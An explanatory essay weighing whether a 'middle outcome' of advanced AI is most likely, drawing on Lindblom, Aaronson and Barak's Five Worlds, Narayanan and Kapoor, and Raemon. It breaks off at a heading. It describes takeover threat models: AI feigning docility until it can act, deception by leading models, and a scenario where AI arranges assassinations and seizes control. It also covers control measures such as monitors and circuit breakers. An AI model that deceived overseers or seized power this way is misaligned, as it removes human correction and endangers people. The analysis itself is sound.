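# Is muddling through the most likely outcome of advanced AI?

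## What "muddling through" means as a forecast

Muddling through means getting by with small, unplanned corrections instead of one comprehensive solution. As a forecast about advanced AI, it describes a long, untidy period without utopia or catastrophe, in which organisations adopt AI slowly, many developers compete, and engineers and governments fix problems as they appear. Critics doubt that such a period can last. Some expect AI to speed up its own development until nobody can keep up, and others expect competition to reduce human control even if the technology advances at a moderate pace.

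Both sides use four terms. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and daily life after its invention, which can take far longer than inventing it. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

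### Lindblom's method

The technical sense of the phrase comes from the study of public administration. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes two ways an official could set policy on inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets, predict the results of each with the best available theory, and choose the one that scored highest. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts from fundamentals each time. Alternatively, the official could pursue a simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one and from each other. Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons", or the branch method, and suspected that it was the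 system, if there was any, behind what people called muddling through.

He defends the branch method on the grounds that officials, politicians and social scientists cannot predict the effects of policy without repeated error, so a plan that has to be right from the start will probably fail. Comparing small changes requires much less knowledge. An official can choose between two procedures for juvenile courts using only the results of similar changes in the past, but would need a theory that no scholar has produced to understand how education, housing, employment and policing together affect juvenile delinquency.

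Lindblom gave four reasons why small steps also keep mistakes from lasting. Earlier steps show what similar steps are likely to do. No single step has to solve the whole problem, so officials don't have to attempt large changes whose effects nobody could predict. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. Officials can also often correct an error sooner if they take small, frequent steps rather than large ones spaced far apart.

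Lindblom acknowledged that the method has no built-in safeguard for all the values at stake, and that officials who practise it may miss excellent policies simply because nothing in earlier steps suggests them. He expected policies to go on being "as foolish as they are wise". He claimed only that for complex problems the method will in many circumstances beat the alternatives, and will certainly beat a futile attempt at "superhuman comprehensiveness".

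Critics thought Lindblom was defending timidity. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through suits only places where existing policies work tolerably well and where the problems and the means of dealing with them change little. Lindblom replied in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a quick series of small changes can transform the existing order sooner than a rare large change, because small changes provoke less opposition. He blamed the slowness of American policy on the many groups with the power to veto change.

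That answer shows that muddling through doesn't have to be slow. It answers Dror's point about continuity less well, and Lindblom's own first reason, that we can learn from past steps about *similar* further steps, depends on continuity. Much of the disagreement is about whether next year's AI systems will resemble last year's closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

In *Incrementalism* (2015), Jonathan Bendor found that Lindblom's complete strategy had almost disappeared, but its main rules of thumb were thriving in many applied fields. Practitioners often combine them with the optimising techniques of the comprehensive approach that Lindblom opposed.

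### Method, path and outcome

The prediction that the world will muddle through AI may be about method, meaning that people will fix problems as they come. It may be about the path, meaning that no single event will decide everything. Or it may be about the outcome, the state of the world on some later date. A middle outcome is one in which, on a stated date, civilisation is recognisably continuous with today's and people still make its main decisions, with neither utopia nor irreversible catastrophe.

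Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. *The future of AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives some examples in its five fictional scenarios, each with two endings.

In its "Diplomacy" scenario, change is fast and includes many decisive events. AI systems accelerate their own improvement, safety tests on an American model cause international alarm and a pause in development, and a second incident pushes governments towards joint controls. In the better ending, a treaty limits the most capable systems to licensed firms. After a year, the treaty's members review it and raise the capability threshold. Then a state outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The theft fails, but investigators learn that someone blackmailed two researchers into sharing secrets,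 so the members suspend new licences and tighten security. The treaty is a bigger step than Lindblom had in mind, but its members keep it working through repeated corrections, while the world economy grows at 7% a year.

An undramatic path can also lead out of the middle. In the centre's "Take-off" scenario, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030. Human leaders keep their posts and approve what the AI recommends, because they have found that it is nearly always right. In the gentler ending there is no coup, but people have largely stopped making the main decisions. Writers on AI call this kind of step-by-step loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

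A middle outcome can also happen when patching fails or when there is little to patch. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits. In one ending, the world is comfortable and AI is an ordinary tool, more because of those limits than because of skilful repair. In the other, a company releases a capable model whose weights anyone can download, with safeguards meant to stop malicious users from retraining it. A research collective breaks the safeguards, automated hacking spreads, and nobody can recall the files. Governments respond with new laws and a permanent cyber-defence effort. By 2029 there is less trust, but the world is entirely recognisable.

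The dispute is about the forecast of outcomes. Claims about method and path usually serve as reasons for that forecast, but they are incomplete. For instance, evidence that companies repair their models well supports a middle outcome only if repairs can keep pace with whatever comes next.

### The Five Worlds

The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published a convenient list of outcomes, *Five Worlds of AI*, in 2023. They modelled it on a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo that described five possible worlds for an open problem in the theory of computation. They concentrated on extreme cases and assigned no probabilities, and they allowed that the real future might be a mixture of these worlds or might shift from one to another.

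| World | What happens | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | Middle outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Fizzle | Progress runs out of steam, or AI stays too costly and unreliable for many jobs. It raises productivity but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. | Yes | Yes |
| Futurama | AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It remains a tool in human hands and does far more good than harm. | Yes | Yes |
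| AI-Dystopia | The technology is much the same as in Futurama, but it brings mass surveillance, heavy job losses and riches for a tiny elite. | Yes | Yes, unless it becomes irreversible |
| Singularia | AI improves itself without human data or hardware, becomes something like an alien civilisation, and treats people with benevolence. | No | No |
| Paperclipalypse | AI becomes equally independent but is hostile or indifferent to people, who die out. | No | No |

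One question in their flowchart is whether civilisation will recognisably continue. It does in Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but not in Singularia and Paperclipalypse. AI-Fizzle belongs with Futurama and AI-Dystopia among the middle outcomes, because it changes civilisation the least.

AI-Dystopia counts as a middle outcome because the members of its tiny elite are still people, and they still make the decisions. It is doubtful whether a dystopia that nobody can undo belongs there too. Aaronson and Barak worried that AI would remove a central protection against oppression, the ability of human beings to refuse or subvert orders. A regime that no longer needs obedient soldiers and clerks might last indefinitely, and that would be an irreversible catastrophe even with humans in charge. So a forecast of a middle outcome is not especially comforting, since it covers some futures that most people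 would hate to live in.

The border between Futurama and AI-Dystopia is also partly a matter of taste. Aaronson and Barak noted that people could disagree about which of the two a given future is, just as they now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a triumph over poverty or a source of inequality. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it could belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. The border between Futurama and AI-Dystopia doesn't affect how likely the middle is, because both worlds are part of it.

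Paperclipalypse is harder to classify. In the version that Aaronson and Barak called canonical, AI systems pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act, so for a time an observer could not tell this world from Futurama. There may be no earlier accident that kills a few thousand people and raises the alarm. Muddling through would also fail as a method in this version, because Lindblom's official learns from errors that are visible and survivable.

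The Centre for Future Generations sorted its scenarios differently, by speed (whether AI-automated research drives rapid gains or progress levels off) and by concentration (whether one developer dominates or several compete). Only the endings show how well things turn out, so middle outcomes appear in more than one scenario. The centre also argued that no future is "business-as-usual", because even wider use of existing AI would change work and culture. A middle outcome can include such changes, because it requires continuity and human decisions but not calm.

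Counting how many scenarios in such a set end in the middle doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations explained that it began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The researchers cut the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten types. They left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures were unlikely. This kind of selection leaves fewer of the quieter futures in the set, regardless of their probability.

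### Where AI stood in December 2026

Of the five worlds, AI-Fizzle has lost the most plausibility since 2023. The strongest models now work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These measurements cover only software, and abilities elsewhere remain uneven. No publicly available system is a superintelligence. Progress could still stall, and AI could still prove too expensive or unreliable for much of the economy, but the levelling-off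 that "Plateau" placed in late 2026 has not happened.

### What "most likely" can mean

Suppose a forecaster gives a middle outcome 40%, catastrophe 35% and utopia 25%. The middle outcome is modal, meaning it is the most probable of the three, but there is still a 60% chance that it won't happen. Which outcome is modal also depends partly on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities.

People sometimes use "most likely" to mean the median outcome rather than the most probable one. If outcomes are ranked, say from worst to best, the median is the one that contains the halfway point of the total probability. Someone who gives catastrophe 45%, muddling through 10% and utopia 45% has muddling through as their median, even though they consider it the least likely of the three. So a forecaster who says "my median scenario is that we muddle through" may be saying little about how probable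 they think it is.

The most demanding reading is that muddling through has a probability above 50%. A middle outcome with a probability that high must also be the most likely outcome and contain the median, but a middle outcome can meet both conditions with a probability of 50% or less.

All three readings need a date. In the worse ending of "Take-off", an American president in 2028 is still bargaining with a company's chief executive over the release of a model. In early 2032, AI systems arrange the assassination of political leaders and take control. A forecast of a middle outcome would have been correct for 2028 but badly wrong for 2033. The Government Office for Science set its scenarios in 2030, and the endings from the Centre for Future Generations mostly fall between 2029 and 2032, so neither set helps much in judging whether a middle outcome would last until 2050.

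The choice of date can matter more than any disagreement about risk. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of leaving the middle for good. The probability of still being there after *n* years is 0.97ⁿ, or about 86% after five years, 47% after twenty-five and 22% after fifty. Someone with this view should call a middle outcome very likely for 2031 and slightly less likely than not for 2051. The constant 3% is a simplification. The yearly risk may climb steeply if AI accelerates its own development, or it may fall towards zero if societies get better at handling the technology, in which case the middle could last a very long time.

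## The case that the middle outcome is the most likely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and they expect it to transform the economy as those did. People and institutions steered earlier general-purpose technologies, slowly and often badly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to steer this one. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future.

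In the world they predict, AI is far more capable than it was in 2025, the big economic changes take decades, and people and organisations hold most of the control. This is a middle outcome, but they think inequality, surveillance, democratic decline and heavy job losses in particular occupations could all get worse, because people will use AI to advance their own interests.

### Four stages and their speed limits

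Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or an organisation decides to use a product. Diffusion, the last stage, often requires firms, laws and habits to change. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down.

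| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of the product with working professionals | The last stretch of product development, and the gap between being capable and being reliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
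| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The gap between the first two stages explains why impressive test results may change little. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. The tasks that would change the profession most if automated, such as preparing a legal filing, are also the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

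Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars to explain why uses that put safety at risk lag furthest behind. AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which gave engineers better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people, so companies had to expand cautiously in each round.

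Other work has milder versions of the same problem. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much one firm's experience can help another. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

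Narayanan and Kapoor's historical model for diffusion is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from them until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. Nobody knew the right arrangement in advance, so industries had to find it by experiment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up from September 2025, gives a more recent example. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts quick.

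People who expect the middle outcome doubt that a large part of the economy will become automatable all at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do, so the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing. AI could eventually do everything people do for a living today without making human labour superfluous. This is one of the weaker steps in the case, because displaced workers could move to other work when machines were narrow. A sufficiently general AI system might learn the new tasks as fast as people invent them.

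The speed limits are also uneven, strict in medicine and aviation but looser in software, where mistakes often do little harm and a computer can check much of the work. AI research is largely software, so the limits may be loosest in the industry that makes AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this. They say their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because the later stages would still take time.

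### How people keep control

Slow adoption would not help much if the systems that people did adopt escaped their control. Narayanan and Kapoor divide that fear into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather prevent very capable systems from gaining power. As they see it, people who worry about superintelligence have given up on doing that and rely entirely on alignment to give powerful systems the right goals.

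They also think that superintelligence is a confused idea. They argue that AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and that AI alone would be far ahead in only a few activities. Chess is one, because it depends so much on fast calculation that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They expect most real work to be different, and as tests they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe that good human forecasters are already about as accurate as chance allows. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since a system that could talk its overseers into anything would make most safeguards useless.

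Their proposed safeguards fall between trusting the model to make safe decisions and having a person approve every action. Requiring approval for every action either turns the person into a rubber stamp or makes the product so slow that a less careful competitor wins. Instead, a company can audit a system before release and monitor it afterwards. It can limit the system's access to what the task requires, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold, and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Most of these ideas come from cybersecurity and the engineering of other dangerous machinery, so they don't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

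If people stay in charge of AI, supervising and instructing it will become a large part of human work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, secure loads and deal with customers and paperwork. Motorway driving is the easiest part of the job to automate, and the rest will take much longer. They expect people to stay in charge mainly because of the market, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Where market pressure isn't enough, they expect regulators to step in.

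Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the market would catch a misaligned system. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. But a system that behaves well until it has real power would pass such tests, and this is the standard version of Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an engineering problem and expect developers to manage it, because AI also helps to detect deception and developers can examine a model's internals. This is a hope that research on detecting deception will keep pace with research that makes models more capable. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is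 a large gap for anyone using it to forecast the future of civilisation as a whole.

### Resilience instead of drastic intervention

Some harm will get past these controls, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. Governments would build it in advance with early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. They would also protect the free press and the labour market, which AI may weaken. More controversially, Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage openly available models and have several regulators instead of one.

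The main alternative is nonproliferation, limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or bans on downloadable models. "AI as Normal Technology" rejects this approach because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to grow harsher every year. Nonproliferation would also leave the world dependent on a few suppliers. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could have similar effects.

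They admit that resilience could backfire. Making AI widely available spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Restricting access has the opposite problem. They therefore doubt that a compromise between the two would work, and advise governments to start with the many measures that help in either case.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI would affect jobs slowly, but he was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against deliberate misuse, and their optimism about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders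 more than attackers.

They have some evidence that it can. Automated tools for finding software flaws are free to download and have outperformed unaided humans for years. These tools ended up strengthening security because defenders used them on their own systems. The transition was rough, though. In the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences will be at real risk this time too.

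Resilience also depends on governments doing ordinary work well, such as funding programmes and coordinating agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan judge the American record underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated veto points, much as Lindblom did in 1979. They expect policymakers who don't improve to be forced into drastic measures that cost more and work less well. This part of the case is therefore partly a recommendation, and the prediction is less secure if policymakers don't follow it.

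### A median outcome without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor call the world they describe "the median outcome" but decline to give it a probability. They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, like the one car insurers have, or an exact model, like the one poker players have. Nobody has either for AI, and estimates of the probability of catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude.

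Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with an asteroid, YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same class. The true risk may be zero, and research may be able to show it. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events that nobody can know in advance.

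Their caution makes it hard to say exactly what they are forecasting. A median outcome need not be probable. They clearly expect the world they describe, but they haven't said that it is more than 50% likely, or even that it is the single most likely outcome.

They also decline to look beyond it. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They tell supporters of faster forecasts that 2027 will look much like 2025, but they give no scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think writing one makes sense only to people who already expect AI to transform everything by a certain year. Their position is consistent, but it means that the best-developed argument for the middle outcome leaves open how long that outcome will last.

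### The 2025 restatement and the 2026 condition

The September 2025 guide reduces the thesis to a claim about causes: benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society, and people can intervene at each step. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers not to treat the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer as evidence for their view, or the next breakthrough as evidence against it. By that standard, AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 don't refute their view, because only evidence about deployment, control or harm could.

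The guide also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor resist a compromise with *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before their essay, in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI 2027*, enough intelligence overcomes the obstacles to using it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence doesn't remove those obstacles. Someone who predicted both a sudden superintelligence and forty years of factory reorganisation would have to explain why the superintelligence didn't speed up the reorganisation. They warn that such mixtures easily become inconsistent, and suggest that their own view may already be the moderate position some people want. Their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, however, so a reader can accept one set and doubt the other, as Thompson did.

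They conclude from this that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A forecaster who agreed would put a lot of probability on both a normal world and a radically different one, and less on anything in between. A median would not summarize those beliefs well.

If Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is entirely wrong, AI-driven research seems the most likely reason. In the guide, they said that their disagreement with *AI 2027* didn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because improved designs can't overcome outside bottlenecks. They added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 this reservation was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and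 until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

The effect of the condition depends on how likely such a discontinuity is. Let *p* be the probability of one before the chosen date, *a* the chance of a middle outcome without one, and *b* the chance of a middle outcome after one. The overall probability of a middle outcome is then (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, the overall probability is 83% when *p* is 10%, 55% when *p* is 50%, and 41% when *p* is 70%. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor have written supports a high value of *a*, but the forecast also depends on *p* and *b*.

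Narayanan didn't concede that a discontinuity would end the middle outcome. He told the conference that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that he took recursive self-improvement seriously but didn't worry much about it. This amounts to a fairly high *b*, at least for jobs. If *p* were 70% and *b* were 60%, the middle outcome would still have a 69% probability. But keeping people employed for some years is easier than keeping them in control of systems that improve faster than anyone can study them, and his point about jobs doesn't settle whether people would stay in control.

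The condition is also no longer remote. METR estimated in November 2026 that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and expected automation to take over AI research gradually. A gradual change might never amount to a discontinuity.

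### The low prior for extraordinary change

That estimate appears in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a November 2026 essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards scepticism. He is arguing with people who believe that AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. The sceptics he calls "responsible" accept that progress is rapid, don't call today's models fancy autocomplete, and don't assume that human minds do anything a machine could never copy. He puts Narayanan, Séb Krier and Steven Pinker in this group. He also points to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued in February 2025 that AI take-off would be relatively slow.

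The people Williams describes predict that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen within a few years. The sceptic argues that this prediction should have a low prior, meaning a low probability before considering any evidence about AI, because extraordinary things rarely happen and most past predictions of this kind would have been wrong. Its supporters therefore need very strong evidence.

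Even with a low prior, the final probability depends heavily on how strong that evidence is. Suppose someone starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees evidence that is twenty times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 99, or about 17%. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, the probability rises to about 50%. So two careful people with the same prior can reach very different probabilities because they interpret the last few years differently.

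The forecasting record is mixed. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a strong track record gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, did much better with a 2021 scenario for the next five years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that he was accurate about the technology and, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its effects on society. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it is roughly what we would expect if AI diffuses slowly, as they argue.

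Williams knows of no knockdown argument for this scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the other side may be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. The best sceptical arguments also concern only speed and scale. They give reasons to expect slower self-improvement, patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual social change than believers expect, but no reason to expect change in a different direction. A sceptic therefore has good reason to expect a middle outcome in 2031, but much less reason to expect one in 2076.

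### Planning for steam in 1712

A different defence of muddling through rests on how little people can foresee about a new technology's effects. A commenter who identifies with the "muddle through" camp made it in reply to *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a LessWrong essay that calls muddling through unsafe without perfect safeguards. The commenter asks readers to imagine someone in 1712 who sees one of the first industrial steam engines, grasps its potential and wants to make sure that it goes well. This person might foresee engines in mills, ships and trains, but not electricity, aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet. The commenter argues that a detailed plan for a permanently good future would certainly have failed, and that any drastic step that partly succeeded would probably have made things worse.

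The commenter also distrusts the people who would carry out such a plan. Somebody would have to hold enormous power over the future, starting with whoever is powerful now, and an authoritarian world with no way out might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. The commenter thinks it is better to work on the problems people can already see.

The commenter applies Lindblom's argument to a longer and more dangerous problem and, like Lindblom, defends muddling through as a method. The commenter says it doesn't guarantee a good result and hesitates even to call one likely. So the comment isn't a forecast of a middle outcome, though it may persuade people to act in ways that make one more or less likely.

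The comparison with steam is less reassuring than it looks. If nobody in 1712 could foresee the engine's consequences, nobody could know that people would survive them. Later generations had more than two centuries to deal with those consequences, and most of the mistakes left enough people alive and in charge to correct them. If AI allows less time, or makes a single mistake irreversible, not being able to foresee its consequences is a reason for more caution, possibly including slower development.

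### The case as numbered premises

Defenders of this case don't all accept every part of it, and none has set it out in quite this form. The first two premises concern the economy and could be true even if people lost control of AI. The case needs premises 3 to 6 to rule out such a loss of control, or at least make it unlikely by the chosen date.

1. AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of deployment matters more than the speed of invention.
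2. Deployment in important work takes decades, because products, habits, organisations and laws change slowly. Evidence about adoption tests this premise.
3. AI that speeds up AI research does not remove these outside limits, or does not become powerful enough to do so before the chosen date. The measured effect of AI on AI research is the main test.
4. Competition does not push companies and states to give up human control faster than customers, courts and regulators can restrain them. The behaviour of rival developers, and of armed forces, bears on this.
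5. Ordinary engineering keeps people in charge of imperfectly aligned systems, and failures show up while they are still small enough to repair. The record of partial fixes, remedies that reduce one observed failure without removing its general cause, tests whether repairs keep pace.
6. Defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do, and governments invest enough in resilience to get through the shocks. Serious incidents, and the response to them, will show whether this holds.
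7. Extraordinary change within a few years has a low prior, and the evidence so far does not outweigh it. Forecasters' probabilities show how differently informed people judge this.
8. Therefore, on the chosen date, a middle outcome is more likely than either utopia or irreversible catastrophe.

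## The case that the middle is only a passing stage

People who reject the middle outcome can accept nearly everything that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of the next few years, including that firms may adopt AI slowly and engineers may repair most of what goes wrong. They object that the world can leave the middle in several ways and probably can't return. AI systems could seize control, people could lose influence bit by bit until their decisions no longer matter, or a small group could use AI to make its own rule permanent. A benevolent superintelligence would also end the middle. Extinct species don't recover, and people who had lost control to far more capable systems would have to win it back from those systems.

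The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes it from the moment when AI is visibly in charge, and expects people to lose their influence gradually. The world could therefore still look like a middle outcome after people had lost the ability to keep it that way.

How strongly a quiet start counts against the critics depends on how soon they expect the middle to end. In the fast version of their argument, AI takes over AI research and progress runs away within a few years. In the slow version, competition and selection end human influence over decades, even if the early systems behave well. Suppose the fast version implies a 50% chance of leaving the middle within three years, and the slow version implies almost no chance before year ten. If three years pass quietly,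 someone who had thought a lasting middle and the fast version equally likely should now consider the lasting middle twice as likely. Someone undecided between a lasting middle and the slow version would learn almost nothing, because three quiet years were nearly certain either way.

Even if the world could never return to the middle after leaving it, that wouldn't show the middle is temporary, because the yearly risk of leaving might fall towards zero. Critics also have to explain what would push the world out, and roughly when.

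### What the slow version takes for granted

Raemon's 2025 LessWrong essay, which prompted the comment about steam engines, describes the slow exit in detail. Raemon was responding to people who imagine a messy, decentralised world where business goes on much as usual, only faster, and things turn out all right. Raemon thinks these people picture only the early years, when events still make sense to humans, before superintelligence has transformed the economy and politics.

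Raemon grants them a lot:

- Superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice.
- Developers can run many experiments on near-human AI, and the results are a reasonable guide to somewhat superhuman systems.
- People tighten their control over superhuman AI step by step, and use it to build defences that stop any system trying to improve itself explosively.
- Something like property rights survives at first, and the Earth is a protected zone.

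The remaining, more pessimistic assumptions are that governments can't agree on a global halt or joint control of development, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

In Charles Stross's science-fiction novel *Accelerando*, muddling through works on a grand scale for a long time. A planet-wide immune system descended from the World Health Organization contains a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines, but later new kinds erupt faster than it can deal with them. Meanwhile, AI systems and uploads (digital copies of human minds) trade through a system that ordinary people are too slow to take part in.

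Raemon guesses that most biological humans would nonetheless die out 10 to 80 years after such a takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This could happen without a massacre. People might dwindle, become uploads without clearly consenting to it, or have to give up their humanity faster than they would like. Raemon is only moderately confident in this view, is very uncertain about the whole model, and considers both the optimistic starting assumptions and the 80-year figure very unrealistic. The assumptions are meant to show that the future wouldn't be safe even if they held.

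The last assumption, that partly aligned AI systems come to dominate the solar system, matters most for anyone forecasting a middle outcome, because by then people no longer make civilisation's main decisions and the middle has already ended. Raemon takes this assumption for granted and argues about what follows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI systems from gaining that kind of power, so they could accept the rest of Raemon's argument without changing their forecast. The argument is much better at explaining why people couldn't regain control, and why AI systems that treated people well when they gained power might later stop.

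### Selection among minds that copy themselves

Raemon takes the reasoning about the aftermath largely from the economist Robin Hanson. For most of history, surplus food tended to increase the population, so most people stayed near subsistence. In the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population. Hanson calls this unusual period the "dream time", when people can afford things that do little for their survival, such as beautiful but inefficient buildings and care for outsiders.

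Digital minds could end the dream time because they are easy to copy and modify. Suppose power stays divided among many groups, and at least one lineage is "grabby", meaning it spreads and takes resources as fast as it can. Its descendants are grabby too and end up with more resources than the rest. Everyone can grow while the solar system has unused matter and energy. After that, one group can grow only at another's expense, and minds that spend resources protecting slow, weak humans fall behind minds that don't.

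A single grabby lineage can be enough to take over a population, and this happens sooner when generations are shorter. As an invented example, suppose one mind in a million belongs to a grabby lineage that grows 10% more per generation than the others. It would make up half the population after about 145 generations. That would take about 3,600 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than three years if a digital generation lasts a week.

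Selection needs variation, though, and digital minds can copy themselves exactly. A population that checked every copy could in principle keep its values, including any fondness for people, for a very long time. But every lineage would have to check its copies, or those that did would have to be strong enough to stop the others.

Raemon's 10 to 80 years also depends on how soon resources become scarce, and even 80 years would require remarkably fast growth. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, which leaves room for about 44 doublings. An economy growing at 3% a year would take about a thousand years to complete them, while one that doubled every year would take 44. Raemon expects events near the limits of intelligence to move hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to, and competition could turn ruthless long before resources ran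 out. But someone who thinks that construction, physical experiments and law will keep growth slow has good reason to expect this danger centuries later.

### Why early kindness might not last

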